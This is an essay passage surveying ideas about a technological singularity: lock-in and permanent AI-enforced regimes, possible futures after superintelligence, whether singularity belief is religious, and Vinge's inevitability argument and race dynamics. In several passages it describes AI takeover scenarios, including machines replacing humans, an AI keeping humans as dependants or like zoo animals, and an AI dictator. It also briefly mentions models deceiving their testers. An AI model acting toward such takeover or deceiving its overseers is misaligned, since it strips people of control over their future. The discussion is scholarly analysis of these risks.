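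MacAskill thinks the subjects of a permanent dictatorship would be more likely to support it than to secretly hate it, because the rulers would have designed them to. Most new minds would probably be AI systems, whose makers would choose their preferences, and parents might eventually choose their children's too. Even without a dictator, a society that passed on its present moral views this reliably might never find out which of them were wrong.

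Outside rivals could still overthrow the regime. The Khmer Rouge lost power in 1979 because Vietnam invaded. A permanent regime therefore needs to rule the whole world, sign treaties that AI enforces on both sides, or exist in a world where defence always beats attack. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage in the past, but only until somebody invented a way round them. MacAskill replies that if defence still has the advantage at technological maturity, nobody will later invent anything to take it away. He suggests that star systems might be so easy to defend that whoever reached them first could keep them indefinitely.

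This is the most speculative step, because nobody knows whether technological maturity is possible. The other steps require technologies that people can at least describe, while this one requires that no further invention will ever upset the balance. A civilization that had stopped making discoveries would have trouble telling whether there were any left to make.

### From ten years to forever

A regime doesn't need all of this on its first day. MacAskill describes a world government that can probably hold power for ten years. It uses those years to secure the next twenty, then those twenty to secure the next forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

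Whether a government can rule for ever depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. Suppose the risk is 5% in each period. If it stays constant, the government will eventually fall, but because the periods double in length, it has about a 51% chance of lasting 82,000 years. If the risk instead halves each period, from 5% to 2.5% to 1.25%, the chance that the government never falls is about 90%. A regime can last for ever only if the risks it faces over infinitely many periods add up to a finite total, a requirement that resembles the Zeno condition for singular growth.

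Rulers might also decide not to make their system permanent. A dictator could hand over power or have second thoughts, and MacAskill accepts that even a world dictatorship would leave the future somewhat open. But he thinks attempts to make a system permanent have been so common in history that somebody will probably try. For example, between 1209 and 1229 the Albigensian Crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. Someone could also try with good intentions. A democrat might think it reckless to leave open the possibility of a fascist government in two hundred years.

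Even some people who take lock-in seriously have doubts about it. Holden Karnofsky, who argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history, listed lock-in among the weakest points in his case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*. He called his treatment of it hand-wavy and noted that no in-depth report supported it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman later wrote such a report, but it could not test a claim about a billion years.

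They also define lock-in more loosely than the word suggests. A feature of the world becomes locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run falls sharply, even if much could still change. For example, if either the United States or China became the world's dominant power, the range of likely futures would be much narrower than before, even if that country's government changed beyond recognition over the next thousand years. MacAskill's estimate that about a third of the uncertainty about the future's value will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover, is about lock-in of this looser kind. One can therefore accept it without expecting history to end.

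### Six futures

The table applies the five senses to six futures that people describe when they talk about a singularity or its absence.

| Future | Do events stop? | Do humans lose authorship? | Is the story out of reach? | Is the argument over how to live settled? | Is change impossible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans die out and machines continue | No | Yes | Perhaps | Not necessarily, since machines may disagree | Not for the machines |
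| Humans live as comfortable dependants | No | Yes, on large matters | Not in daily life | Perhaps, among humans | Only if humans can't take control back |
| One regime rules permanently | No | Depends who rules | Probably not | No, though nobody may argue | Yes, in whatever the regime has fixed |
| Technology stops advancing | No | No | No | Not necessarily | No |
| Humans merge with machines | No | Depends who counts as human | Probably, for people like us | No | Only if people fix their own beliefs |
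| Many powers compete and change fast | No | Depends whether the powers are human | Probably | No | No, unless defence always wins |

Events continue in all six. Even if humans died out and left no machines behind, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would rebuild civilization in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If all life on Earth died, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. Both estimates are guesses, but they suggest that even the end of life on Earth might not stop events altogether.

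Machines that outlived humanity would probably build a growing civilization. History would then continue, but that alone is no reason for comfort. The machines' civilization could still be worse than ours, and MacAskill expects most readers to think it would be.

The life of comfortable dependants is closest to what worried Kojève, who expected people at the end of history to become contented animals. Walker describes how a trip to Japan in 1959 made him less sure. Kojève thought Japan had enjoyed centuries without civil war or invasion, and that its aristocrats had put their ambition into Noh theatre and flower arranging, which he called a form of snobbery. When Walker suggested that people without useful work might live this way, Fukuyama replied that many already do, and cited video games. But Fukuyama doesn't expect useful work to disappear, and he thinks a basic income will never be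 a workable substitute for it, because people get their dignity from being useful to others.

How far such people still direct their own history depends on their arrangement with the AI. Sharma, Kumar and Jakhar take four possibilities from the physicist Max Tegmark, ranging from a benevolent AI dictator, under which humans are safe but control nothing, to an "enslaved god", which humans fully control and might use to destroy one another. In a more extreme case, the AI keeps humans as a zookeeper keeps animals. A keeper could record the incidents and rivalries among zoo animals as a history, but we would not say that the animals direct it.

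Under the permanent regime, argument could stop without the underlying conflict being settled. If rulers design their subjects to admire them, nobody will argue, but the admiration will be worthless to the rulers. Kojève's master had the same problem, because recognition is worth having only from someone free to withhold it. By Kojève's standard, history would have stopped partway, with the struggle for recognition unresolved and nobody able to resume it.

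A plateau in technology would do the least to end history. It would remove what Fukuyama thinks drives history, but people could go on fighting over religion and territory with the same weapons for a thousand years, as they often did before 1800. A merger of humans and machines is harder to classify. Kurzweil counts the merged beings as human, so for him humans would still be making history. Fukuyama wrote in 1999 that altering human nature would end human history and begin a different one, so he would presumably say that the same merger ends human history.

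Merged minds could also fix their beliefs permanently without a regime forcing them to. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to edit their own beliefs. A zealot could choose to be certain of his religion whatever the evidence, and others might face social pressure to make themselves unable to hold some abhorrent opinion. If such people held power and lived for thousands of years, the effect would be much like that of a permanent regime.

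A singularity may first lead to fast change among many powers, the opposite of lock-in. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he had no clue what a good society shared by humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. If he is typical, people would enter such a world without having settled how to live.

### The singularity that is already over

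The best argument against the claim that a singularity would end history is that one may already have happened. In a short blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi proposed that the singularity was the industrial revolution and "was over by the close of 1918."

Shalizi finds everything people expect of a singularity in the long nineteenth century. Technology grew exponentially, and even geniuses failed to extrapolate its course. It disoriented people, changed how society was organized and abolished old limits of distance and time. People came to live and work as parts of machines. Markets and modern bureaucracies, which he describes as vast inhuman systems for processing information, drew in more and more of the world. He says they treat even the men and women who operate them "like straw dogs".

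Cosma Shalizi introduces the idea that the singularity has already happened as a "semi-crank pet notion", but the economic historian Brad DeLong took it seriously. In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, DeLong (2013) argues that before 1800 the economy was the background to history, working much the same at the end of any century as at the beginning. From about 1750, changes in how people produced and consumed things became the main events. If so, history continued through this singularity, with economic change as its new subject.

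DeLong also thinks the transition is unfinished. At least a quarter of the 7.2 billion people alive when he wrote still lived much as their pre-industrial ancestors had, and only 5% lived in countries with an average income above $40,000 a year. He expects the rest of the world's modernization to take much of the next two centuries.

One could object that Shalizi's list omits what Vinge considered essential, a mind greater than a human one. No such mind appeared in the nineteenth century, and Shalizi himself says that markets and bureaucracies are not intelligent as we experience intelligence. If we use the word "singularity" as Vinge did, this is enough to reject Shalizi's claim that it has already happened. But it doesn't support the claim that history would end, because life changed almost beyond recognition, through systems that no individual understood or controlled, and none of the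 five endings followed. Kojève might have objected, since he dated the end of history to 1806, in the middle of these changes, but the wars and revolutions after 1918 were largely about how to live.

Anyone who expects the next transition to end history therefore has to identify a relevant difference from earlier ones. Several differences are candidates, but each makes only some of the endings more likely.

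Industrial machines replaced human muscle, but people still made the decisions. A bureaucracy may have treated its clerks as disposable, but every order had to go through a clerk, who could understand it, refuse it or quietly obstruct it. If AI systems made the decisions too, humans could lose their role in shaping history in a way that factory workers never did.

The speed of the change also matters. DeLong's singularity ran from 1776 to 1914, about five generations, and each one grew up regarding its parents' novelties as normal. Fukuyama expects AI to move much faster and to leave social institutions further behind than earlier technology did. If the whole change took ten years, the same people would live through all of it, and many would probably lose track of what was happening.

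Industrial-age rulers also died. Fukuyama told Walker that life extension would be a social disaster because societies need each generation to make way for the next, and he cited Fidel Castro and Francisco Franco as leaders who had lasted too long. Digital minds would not have to die. Combined with loyal enforcers and no rivals, this would make lock-in possible for the first time, but only if AI can do what MacAskill expects.

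DeLong thinks people may never again see such a profound change happen so quickly. He could be right if AI turns out to be the latest stage of the industrial transition. The case against him depends on AI bringing a different kind of change, in which people lose control of decisions or human nature itself changes.

### Change without a common thread

Historians normally tell the story of something that lasts while it changes, such as a nation or humanity as a whole. The England of 1900 was very unlike the England of 1700, but both belong in a history of England. In *History in Times of Unprecedented Change* (2019), the historical theorist Zoltán Boldizsár Simon argues that people now expect a different kind of change from technologies such as AI and human enhancement. They imagine a future that does not develop out of the past, in which something new appears and takes over as the subject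 of the story.

A superintelligence would be a new subject in this sense. A history of humanity could describe its arrival but might then have to stop, as a biography stops at its subject's death, while events went on. Simon's break is therefore close to the loss of authorship, except that the old story would also have no natural sequel. He thinks people need another concept of history, one that allows for such changes, but he does not conclude that history is over. His argument is about what people expect, so it would remain interesting even if no superintelligence ever came.

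The break probably would not be so clean, however. AI systems learn from human writing, and the first superintelligence would probably know more human history than any human. A history of the machines would have to begin with the people who built them and the text used to train them, just as a history of the United States begins with other countries.

People are also poor judges of such breaks while living through them. The French revolutionaries were so sure they had left the past behind that they restarted the calendar at Year I. Napoleon abolished the new calendar at the start of 1806, nine months before the battle that Kojève took for the end of history. In 1856 Alexis de Tocqueville showed that much of the revolutionaries' centralized government had grown up under the kings they overthrew.

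## Whether belief in the singularity is religious

A movement that restarts the calendar because the old world is over looks rather like a religion, and critics have long said that people who expect a singularity do too. They often call the singularity "the rapture of the nerds". Many American evangelicals believe that in the rapture, Christ will gather his followers into the sky and leave everyone else behind.

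Scholars tend to use two other words, "eschatology" and "millenarianism". Eschatology is a doctrine about the end of the present world and what follows it. Millenarianism is the expectation of an imminent, total and collective transformation of the world into a perfected one.

People who call belief in the singularity religious may mean that it resembles religious beliefs, that it descends from them, that its holders lack adequate evidence for it, or that it serves as a religion for them. Any of these could be true without the others. Only a lack of evidence would be a reason to reject the belief, though the others might be reasons to check the evidence more carefully.

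### Resemblance

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, has made the best-known case that belief in the singularity resembles religious belief. As Geraci and Robinson recount, he compared the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts such as 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch and Revelation. In both he found people who divide the world into good and bad and feel alienated from it as it is. They expect a transcendent new world to end the division, and they expect to live there in purified bodies.

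Kurzweil fits this description well. He thinks biology keeps human minds slow and mortal, and that escaping it will make life "truly meaningful". He expects that people who have become software will be able to project new bodies whenever they want. He also hopes to recreate his dead father. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him admitting that a philosopher might deny the result was his father, then arguing that it would be more like his father than his father would be if he were still alive.

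Belief in the singularity does not perfectly match ancient apocalyptic belief. In *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, an entry in CDAMM, an academic dictionary of apocalyptic movements, Susannah Crockford points out that ancient apocalyptic writers thought the present world was evil. In Geraci's modern examples, the world is only ignorant and inadequate, and evolution takes the role of God.

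The theologian Ronald Cole-Turner compared Kurzweil with the writer Hal Lindsey, whose *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) sold millions of copies. Lindsey expected the rapture, then seven years of tribulation, then Christ's return and a thousand years of peace. After a last rebellion, Christ would take apart the atoms of the galaxy and reassemble them as a new heaven and earth. Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, with the singularity at the end of the fifth and the spread of intelligence through the universe in the sixth.

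Cole-Turner found that Kurzweil and Lindsey both expect the great change within a generation and claim to know its stages in advance. Kurzweil also discusses a suggestion that advanced civilizations eventually leave this universe for one they have made, which reminded Cole-Turner of the rapture. But the two disagree about who causes the change. Lindsey treats humans mostly as bystanders whose technology makes things worse, while Kurzweil has them build the machines that start it.

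Good's argument has much less of this, since it doesn't involve alienation or the need for a new body. His 1965 paper opens by saying that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, which sounds like a promise of salvation. But the argument doesn't depend on that sentence, and in autobiographical notes from 1998 Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

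Many people who expect superintelligence now fear it in the same way. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10%. Defenders cite such fears to show that the belief isn't a disguised hope of heaven. This reply only partly succeeds, because Christian eschatology includes frightening events too. But the faithful escape in Lindsey's story, while the extinction Hubinger describes would kill the people who had predicted it along with everyone else, with no new world or purified bodies to follow.

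Even if a prediction perfectly resembled a religious belief, that would not show it was false. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had expanded from a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle, an atheist, disliked the idea partly because it sounded like Genesis, and in 1951 Pope Pius XII welcomed it for much the same reason. Neither reaction was evidence for or against the theory. In the 1960s astronomers detected radiation left over from the universe's hot early state, and most of them accepted the theory.

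### Descent

People who notice that belief in the singularity resembles religious belief often conclude that one came from the other. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci wrote that the belief in transcendently intelligent computers and uploaded minds results from pervasive "Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs".

In *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, the political theorist Ben Jones explains why resemblance alone doesn't prove that religion influenced a secular text. Religious influence would produce similar images, but so could other causes, just as a driveway may be wet because of a sprinkler rather than rain. When President George W. Bush announced military strikes on Afghanistan in 2001, he said that terrorists might "burrow deeper into caves". Two scholars saw an allusion to Revelation, where the wicked hide in caves from the wrath of God. Jones suggests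 the more obvious explanation that Bush mentioned caves because the Taliban were hiding in them.

He proposes that scholars claim a religious influence on a secular thinker only when that thinker explicitly mentions religious apocalyptic texts, figures or ideas. Friedrich Engels meets this standard, for instance, because he praised the Reformation preacher Thomas Müntzer and interpreted Müntzer's kingdom of God as a communist ideal.

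Some believers in a singularity explicitly connect it to religion. The physicist Frank Tipler predicts that future computers will simulate everyone who ever lived, and thinks St Paul was "completely accurate" to promise the dead a spiritual body. In a 2006 document, the Mormon Transhumanist Association listed parallels between the singularity and the Mormon Millennium. Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome the limits of human nature, and Mormon transhumanists think that doing so may fulfil prophecy.

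Another link to religion is Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and paleontologist who died in 1955. Teilhard thought evolution was forming a layer of shared thought around the Earth, the "noosphere", and would end with humanity united with God at what he called the Omega Point. Tipler adopted the term. The futurist John Smart often remarks that Teilhard's vision closely resembles his own, in which a global network links people and machines into one mind. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism", wrote the introduction to the English translation of Teilhard's main book.

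Kurzweil's case is less clear. He contrasts his views with those of traditional religions, which he accuses of making excuses for death. But in a dialogue with Bill Gates in *The Singularity Is Near*, he says that people need a new religion, and that a universe saturated with intelligence would be "about as close to God as I can imagine". This shows that he finds religious ideas appealing, but it doesn't show that he got his dates or graphs from them. Good's argument uses no religious premise.

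Jones accepts that his rule will miss influences nobody acknowledges. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen thinks there must be some, since even a staunch atheist grows up surrounded by the idea of an afterlife and may be tempted to reinterpret it scientifically. The best evidence for Geraci's claim is a comparison with Japan, which pioneered robotics but, in his account, did not develop the same apocalyptic expectations. According to the CDAMM entry, he attributes this to Shinto, which holds that spiritual power is present in all things, so a robot can have a soul without any break in history. The comparison is suggestive, but Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides religion.

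The sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, gives the idea a longer and more mixed history. He traces modern hopes of transforming humanity through technology to Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626), about an island whose scientists work on "effecting all things possible", including longer life and new species. In 1769 Denis Diderot imagined taking brains apart and rebuilding them later, and thought sophisticated machines might have minds. The Marquis de Condorcet expected reason to conquer disease and perhaps death. In the 1920s the Marxist scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal wrote about people choosing their genes and linking their brains to machines. Hughes agrees that these hopes draw on older promises of a perfected world, but many of the people in his history wanted to replace religion.

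This ancestry does little to discredit the idea of the singularity, because much of modern medicine shares it. Bacon's scientists also wanted to cure diseases and transplant one species into another, and researchers have since developed vaccines and moved genes between species.

In *Federov's Rapture*, the novelist Charlie Stross linked transhumanism to the Russian religious philosopher Nikolai Fedorov, who had wanted science to raise the dead. A commenter in a forum discussion of the piece enjoyed the history but called the argument "guilt-by-association". Philosophers call this mistake the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it.

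Knowing the origins of a belief can still help us decide where to look for errors. Someone who badly wants to avoid death has a motive to overestimate the chance that machines will save them. Kevin Kelly, founding editor of *Wired*, once suggested that people tend to predict that this rescue will come just before they expect to die. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked this against a collection of AI predictions and found no such pattern, though wishful thinking may have affected the predictions in some other way.

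### Belief without adequate evidence

A fideist holds a belief on faith, without needing evidence. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello (2012) argue that this describes anyone who expects superintelligent machines within a century. They compare the singularity with the miracles of Christianity because all are important, unseen and distant in time. They say a rational person who believes in such an event must have either direct observations to support it or a valid argument whose premises are each more likely than not.

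They then examine Chalmers's three-premise argument, which goes from human-level AI to something better and finally to superintelligence. They accept that it is valid but think the first premise is uncertain, because human minds might process information in ways that no ordinary computer can. They also saw no sign in 2012 that human-level AI was coming. In their view, a sharp toddler made "a mockery" of any machine that tried to hold a conversation. They wrote that no machine could take a mathematical description of a simple function and write a program to compute it, which students do in introductory classes.

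These observations were meant to show that believers had no evidence, but they are now out of date. Language models converse fluently and routinely write such programs. In a reply printed with the chapter, Vinge said that the programming task already sounded feasible for the computers of 2012. It is still possible that minds do something computers can't, but that possibility alone is weak grounds for calling the opposite view faith.

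The three critics also objected that believers never explain how superhuman intelligence would differ from human intelligence, and this objection has held up better. Vinge gave the example of a machine that equals a human in conversation and then runs much faster. The critics had already dismissed speed, arguing that a computer fast enough to play perfect chess by checking every possibility would not be very impressive. That argument is fair for chess but less convincing for a machine that could do a century of competent research in a year.

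Their standard of rationality is also odd. Suppose someone gives the first premise a 60% probability, and gives the second and third 60% each if the premises before them are true. Each premise is more likely than not, so the person meets the minimum standard. But the chance that all three are true is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so this person should not expect superintelligence by that route. A researcher who thinks the chance is 22% and wants to prepare for it doesn't believe in the singularity in the relevant sense, so can't be a fideist about it.

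Vinge answered that pure deduction is of little use outside mathematics and that experiments on the future are rarely possible, so planners consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He added that some of the people involved might be "somewhat fideistic" and that this was fine, because entrepreneurs without any faith would produce fewer failures but also fewer innovations. This defends faith as a motive for building things, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether superintelligence is coming.

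The charge is much stronger against the claim that people will survive death as computer files, which the philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2012) examines in *Software Immortals*, published in the same book. Kurzweil, Moravec and Tipler all hold some version of the view that a person is a pattern of information. If so, a computer that runs the same pattern is the same person, whatever it is made of.

Under the pattern theory, a copy of a person is the same person as the original, so two copies must also be the same person as each other. But one could be learning the violin in Vienna while the other was asleep in Tokyo, so they are clearly two people. Kurzweil concedes that even a single copy of his mind, if made while he was still alive, would not be him, and that destroying the original afterwards would not change this. Proudfoot points out that the pattern theory must then be false. Kurzweil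 writes that he remains committed to it "despite these dilemmas", and she compares this with Voltaire's description of faith as believing what seems false to our understanding.

He could answer, as the philosopher Derek Parfit argued, that having a copy carry on might be "about as good as ordinary survival", even if the copy is strictly someone else. But that is different from promising immortality, and the difference would matter to many people.

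Moravec expects future machines to bring back the dead by reconstructing them from clues scattered around the solar system. Proudfoot replies that the clues will fit many possible pasts. The same problem applies to recreating Kurzweil's father, since many slightly different men could have left the same letters and photographs. Proudfoot also asks why vastly superior minds would bother. Tipler thinks they would feel an obligation to the species that produced them, on the principle of honouring one's parents. As Proudfoot says, that is a human principle, and we don't go to much trouble for our own primate relatives.

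Nick Bostrom, writing as a future being, promises that life after the singularity will hold joys beyond imagination. Proudfoot compares this to the view of the twelfth-century rabbi Moses Maimonides that no living person could comprehend the bliss of the world to come. People can't have much evidence that such bliss is coming if they can't say what it consists of.

Proudfoot adds that the singularity's emotional appeal as a treatment for the fear of death does not make the idea false. Her arguments are about uploading, resurrection and bliss, but a machine could become superintelligent and improve its successors even if humans remained mortal.

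### Prophets, communities and moving dates

Some critics focus more on how believers behave than on what they think. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) recalls that he studied accelerating change in the 1990s, believed he had discovered the subject, and then found "a whole cult" growing up around it. He kept his distance because its members sounded unscientific. The BBC later considered his own work for a television programme and found it too speculative.

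An anthropologist studying belief in the singularity as a religion would have plenty to record. Kurzweil's book includes a joke picture of him as a street prophet. In 2009 he helped found Singularity University, where, according to Hughes, entrepreneurs spent tens of thousands of dollars to meet investors and one another. Hughes also called Yudkowsky's institute "messianic" because it hoped to build a friendly machine that would protect everyone from unfriendly ones.

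Most members of the World Transhumanist Association would reject the description of their beliefs as religious. Hughes cites a 2007 survey of the association, which had about 5,000 members. More than nine in ten respondents expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention. Two-thirds called themselves atheist, agnostic or something similar, while about a third claimed a religion or spirituality. The survey measured how respondents saw themselves, so it doesn't rule out religious habits they hadn't noticed. It also covers transhumanists in general, only a minority of whom expected a singularity by 2050.

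Cannon (2011), in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, reasonably argues that the singularity is compatible with religious views but is not itself a religion. Two people can believe the same forecast, one as part of a faith and the other as a guess about computers, but their reasons do not affect whether it is right.

Religious groups are also notorious for predicting events by dates that pass without them. According to Cole-Turner, the first Christians expected the general resurrection within a few decades, and as generations passed they revised their expectations and kept the faith. Lindsey thought everything might be over within forty years or so of the founding of Israel in 1948. The sceptic Michael Shermer makes the comparison in *In the Year 9595* (2012), where he predicts that the singularity is ten years away "and always will be."

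People tell the same joke about fusion power, which nobody considers a religion. Engineers are often too optimistic. A predicted date would be suspicious if it only ever moved later, and only because the last one had passed. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates in both directions and published its reasons, so the comparison to religion does not fit its forecasts well.

The argument became topical again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the industry was "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years training leading AI models there and at OpenAI. Hubinger's estimate was part of a public statement supporting him. That week the historian Nils Gilman published an interview with Kelly, *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026), in which Kelly complains that people expect AI either to bring heaven on earth or to kill everyone,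 with "nothing in between". He expects slow, uneven improvement that keeps creating new problems. Kelly is himself a Christian, who had a religious awakening in Jerusalem on an Easter morning, while the engineers he criticizes as too religious are mostly secular.

His complaint is unfair to Hubinger. Someone who puts extinction this decade at a little over 10% thinks there is nearly a 90% chance of something else, which includes most of the outcomes in between. Gilman also reports a complaint that the figure seems to have no basis. That is a better objection, but it is about evidence and would apply equally to an unsupported forecast of wheat prices.

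Gilman's title comes from Eric Voegelin, a political philosopher who wrote about communism and fascism in the mid-twentieth century. To "immanentize the eschaton" is to try to bring about the end of history in this world by human effort. Gilman thinks Silicon Valley does this whether it expects abundance or extinction, because in both cases a small group of initiates believes it is overseeing the last judgment. He adds that the story is flattering to chief executives because it presents them as prophets or even gods.

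He may be right about the executives, but Jones names Voegelin among the scholars whose approach drew two important criticisms in the 1960s. Judith Shklar objected that looking for similarities everywhere hides important differences, and that communism could not be millennial because it never promised eternal salvation. Hans Blumenberg thought critics often used such labels to make modern ideas look illegitimate. He also distinguished eschatology, in which something breaks into history from outside, from a theory of progress, which extends what is already happening.

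By Shklar's standard, Kurzweil is closer to a millennial prophet than Marx was because, unlike Marx, he promises an end to death. Good and Hubinger make no such promise. By Blumenberg's standard, even Kurzweil is a theorist of progress, because he predicts the singularity by extending a curve. Scholars dispute Blumenberg's distinction, but the two tests show that we learn little about what someone expects from the word "apocalyptic" alone.

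Gilman's charge also doesn't fit people like Coxon well. Someone who gives up his place at an AI company to demand that his colleagues stop doesn't gain much status inside the company, though he may gain some outside it. And even if the people who build AI do enjoy feeling important, that isn't evidence about whether their machines will become superintelligent. The scientists of the Manhattan Project probably felt important too, but that had no bearing on whether the bomb would work.

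### What would show them wrong?

A fairer way to compare these people is to ask what would convince each of them that they were wrong. The answer can differ from one belief to another, even for the same person. Kurzweil has a bet on the Turing test that he could publicly lose. But he also calls an intelligent universe "the ultimate destiny of the Singularity" and sets no deadline for it, so any setback could count as a delay. The charge of being religious therefore largely fits his talk of destiny but not his hardware forecasts, whether or not they are accurate.

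Tipler's belief in resurrection was less testable than it looked. His theory required the universe to stop expanding and collapse, because the collapse would supply unlimited energy for computing. In 1998 astronomers announced that the expansion was speeding up. Tipler replied that intelligent life would one day make the universe collapse anyway.

Vinge did much better, because he gave a range of dates and named a sign that would count against his prediction. In 2007 he also gave a talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen". Good never listed what would refute his claim, but it would be refuted if progress failed to speed up after machines took over the design of machines.

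Yudkowsky treats belief as a matter of probability. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with Horgan, he talks about being well calibrated, which means that about 99 in every 100 things you consider 99% likely turn out to be true. This standard is demanding, but a single failure proves little, and Yudkowsky told Horgan that the deadline for making AI safe is unknown. If a badly built superintelligence did kill everyone, as he predicts, nobody would be left to confirm the prediction.

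Hubinger's estimate has a date but would be nearly as hard to refute. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of human extinction this decade at 0.1% and Hubinger at 10%. If humanity survives the decade, the sceptic gave that outcome 99.9% and Hubinger gave it 90%, so the evidence favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.11. To learn who was right, people need the two to disagree about things that happen sooner and more often, such as whether the next model will try to deceive its testers.

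Kenyon Review's *About the "Singularity"* (2013) argues that asking whether Kurzweil's idea is true misunderstands prophecy, which is valuable for what it reveals about how people see themselves. That may be the best way to read a science-fiction novel, but Kurzweil has bet money on his prediction. Readers who don't hold him to being right or wrong are treating him more like a religious figure than he asked to be treated.

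Critics should also have to say what would prove them wrong. No single year's events could refute a prediction that the singularity will always be ten years away. Kelly told Gilman that people can recognize a singularity only in retrospect, as with the invention of language, and that this one will therefore always seem about to happen. Every point on an exponential curve does look like the moment before takeoff. But people can define a milestone beforehand, such as the first AI that does research better than the best human teams, and then check whether it has arrived. If it arrives and progress then races ahead, Kelly should admit that this singularity was visible at the time.

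## Whether expecting a singularity discourages people from acting

Critics also worry about what the belief does to the people who hold it. Someone who thinks machines are about to transform everything may see little point in a pension, a treaty or a twenty-year research project. There are at least four ways to reach that conclusion:

- The singularity will come whatever people do.
- Nobody can foresee what comes after it, so nobody can plan for it.
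- Superintelligent machines will solve today's problems, so people needn't work on them now.
- Ordinary politics will soon be irrelevant, so it doesn't matter who wins elections or what laws they pass.

The argument about planning depends on the strong form of Vinge's unpredictability claim, which does not hold in general. People who are merely unsure about the future still have reason to plan. A woman who thinks there is a 60% chance that money won't matter by the time she retires still has reason to save for a pension, because she thinks there is a 40% chance she will need one.

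Waiting for AI can be reasonable, though. Suppose a research project would take people twenty years, and five years from now AI will start doing the same work ten times as fast. If people start today, they will have done a quarter of the project when AI takes over, and AI will finish the rest in 18 months, six and a half years from now. If they wait, AI will do the whole project in two years and finish seven years from now. Five years of human work therefore bring the result forward by only six months, which might still be worth it for a cancer drug. If the AI never arrives, people who waited five years for it will finish at least five years late.

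This reasoning doesn't apply to making the AI itself safe, because people have to do that before it arrives. The argument about politics is weak for a similar reason. If the transition could put one government or company in charge for a very long time, it matters more than usual who holds office when it begins.

That leaves the claim that the singularity will come whatever people do.

### Vinge's inevitability claim

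Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He thought progress towards it would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. In his view, every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding such advances by law or custom "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

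Later in the same paper, Vinge called the singularity an inevitable consequence of human competitiveness and the possibilities of technology, but added, "And yet ... we are the initiators." He thought people could still influence its outcome because they can "establish initial conditions". For example, he wanted researchers to build decision-support systems that users could guide as well as consult.

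History gives some support to Vinge's argument against bans. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme. But after scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many countries banned human cloning, and nobody is known to have cloned a person. Those bans were much easier to keep because a cloned baby gives a country no advantage over its rivals. Superintelligence would give it an enormous advantage, as Vinge said. However, training a leading AI model currently takes huge data centres, which are harder to hide than a germ laboratory and need chips that only a few companies can make.

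Vinge also ignored the value of delay. A ban that held for ten years and then collapsed would have failed by his standard, but it would have given safety researchers ten more years to work.

### The idle argument

Ancient philosophers knew a general version of this kind of fatalism as the "idle argument", which Cicero recorded in *De Fato* in 44 BC. According to the argument, if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't either way. One or the other is fated, so calling a doctor is pointless.

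Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed that everything is fated but rejected this conclusion. He replied that some events are fated only in combination with others. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, it is absurd to say that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. In the same way, you may be fated both to call a doctor and to recover because you called.

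An outcome can be certain and still depend on what people do, so it is a mistake to conclude that a certain singularity would happen whether or not people act. Vinge expected the singularity because he expected people to compete to build it. If they all stopped, that reason would no longer hold.

Chrysippus's reply is less helpful to any one person who wants to stop the singularity. Suppose ten companies each have an independent 10% chance of building superintelligence in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. If one company quits, the chance falls to 61%. If all ten quit, it falls to zero. A conscientious director may therefore conclude, without believing in fate, that quitting alone achieves very little. Fishing fleets face the same problem when each would benefit from a limit on everyone's catch. The usual solution is an agreement that binds all of them, which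 Vinge thought nobody could achieve.

### How the belief could make itself true

Fisher and Severini argue that believing human-level AI is inevitable makes such an agreement harder. People who are convinced that someone will soon build it feel enormous pressure to get there first. If human-level AI does become inevitable, they write, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

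A company might prefer that nobody build superintelligence, but would rather be first than second if someone does. Its best choice is to hold back if it thinks its rivals would too, but to race if it is sure they will build it anyway. When its rivals see it racing, they become surer that restraint is hopeless, and every company could end up in a race that none of them wanted.

Fisher and Severini add a "competition explosion" to the two processes Chalmers identified, explosions of intelligence and speed. They also separate people who consider the transformation certain from those who consider it only likely. Bostrom belonged to the second group in 2009, when he listed two conditions for a posthuman future and said neither was guaranteed. Sam Altman, who called the coming future "unstoppable" in 2021, belonged to the first.

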